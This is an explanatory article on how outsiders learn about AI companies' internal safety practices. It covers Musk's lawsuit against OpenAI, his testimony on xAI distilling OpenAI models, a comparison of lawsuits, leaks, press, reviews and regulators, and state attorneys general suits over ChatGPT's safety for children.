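A court ruling on the nonprofits' subpoenas is hard to find, possibly because lawyers can issue subpoenas without first asking a judge. Under Rule 45(d), the recipient can ask a court to cancel or narrow an excessive demand, but has to find a lawyer to do it. The absence of a ruling therefore does not show that the demands were proper.

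### What Musk had to reveal

Suing also exposed Musk and his own AI company, xAI, to scrutiny. He had asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to exclude evidence about xAI's business. She mostly refused, because Musk's financial interest in hurting a competitor was relevant to whether jurors should believe him.

On 30 April 2026 OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, that is, trained its own model to imitate them. Musk answered that "generally all the AI companies" do this. When Savitt pressed him, Musk said, "Partly." He added that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice, according to AI Law Wiki, which credits WIRED's report.

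His answer is good evidence about xAI, since he runs the company and had good reason to deny it, but weak evidence about other companies, because he did not say how he knew what they did. The exchange also shows that a lawsuit can reveal things about the company that brings it, even when nobody was investigating that company.

*OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that, the same day, Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document, which opened the way for potentially damaging evidence about his 2025 takeover offer. His texts with Zuckerberg also became public. Musk could withstand all this, but a former employee thinking of suing an AI company would have to expect questions about their finances, relationships and old messages, and might decide to talk to a reporter instead.

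### Lawsuits, leaks, reporters, reviews and regulators

Each way of finding out about an AI company has its own weaknesses. The speeds in the table come from OpenAI's case, and the other entries are general judgements.

| Method | Speed | What outsiders can check | Scope | Risk to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | 17 months from Musk's federal complaint to the main release | Filed documents and sworn testimony | What bears on the legal claims | High for a plaintiff, lower for a witness who is forced to testify |
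| Leak | About a week from the exit-agreement story to OpenAI's retreat | The documents, if someone publishes them | Whatever the leaker can reach | High, including job, equity and legal action |
| Press investigation | About 18 months for The New Yorker's article | Named sources and published papers | Whatever reporters pursue | Depends on reporters keeping names secret |
| Company-commissioned review | Under four months for WilmerHale | Only what the company publishes | Set by the company | The company may learn who spoke |
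| Regulator | Varies widely | Published findings, often without the papers behind them | Set by the regulator's powers | Lower where the law protects whistleblowers |

Leaks work best when a document proves the claim by itself, as the exit agreements did. They work less well for a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo, where someone has to question the people involved.

Regulators can be fast and reliable when they have the authority to investigate an obvious event. Shapira cites a study of 42 airline crashes in which Wall Street Journal reporters identified the right cause 41 times. He credits their accuracy partly to prompt official reports and partly to how hard it is to hide why an aircraft crashed. Outsiders can't see when an AI company skips a safety review, so a regulator would have to require companies to report it.

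A regulator's decision can also leave important questions unanswered. Around October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided not to object to OpenAI's new structure. Gonzalez Rogers let witnesses mention the negotiations but kept the outcome from the jury. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so she thought the evidence would give a one-sided account that Musk's lawyers could not cross-examine.

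### What the state attorneys general could demand

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

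These claims should give the states more direct access to safety records than Musk's claims gave him. The states can argue that they need test results, internal warnings, user complaints and records of decisions to release a model despite known problems, so that they can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its employees knew. They could probably also get the Deployment Safety Board's records for any version of ChatGPT named in their complaints.

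A state would have a harder time justifying requests for other records. The unreviewed test in India ran through Microsoft's Bing, so it has little to do with how OpenAI advertised ChatGPT to American families. The Superalignment team's computing budgets concern future systems. A state could request those budgets if it alleged that OpenAI had misled consumers about how much it spent on safety, but a judge might find the connection too weak. The reported letter about Q* is even less relevant to these claims.

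The states have some advantages over a private plaintiff. They can sue without having donated to OpenAI, they are not its competitors, and many attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. But OpenAI can still claim privilege and ask for protective orders, and state courts apply their own rules on sealing. The states could also settle for money and promises of better safeguards without making the evidence public. Minnesota took the tobacco industry's money and also made the documents from its case public, and a state that wanted OpenAI's safety records to be public would have to insist on something similar.
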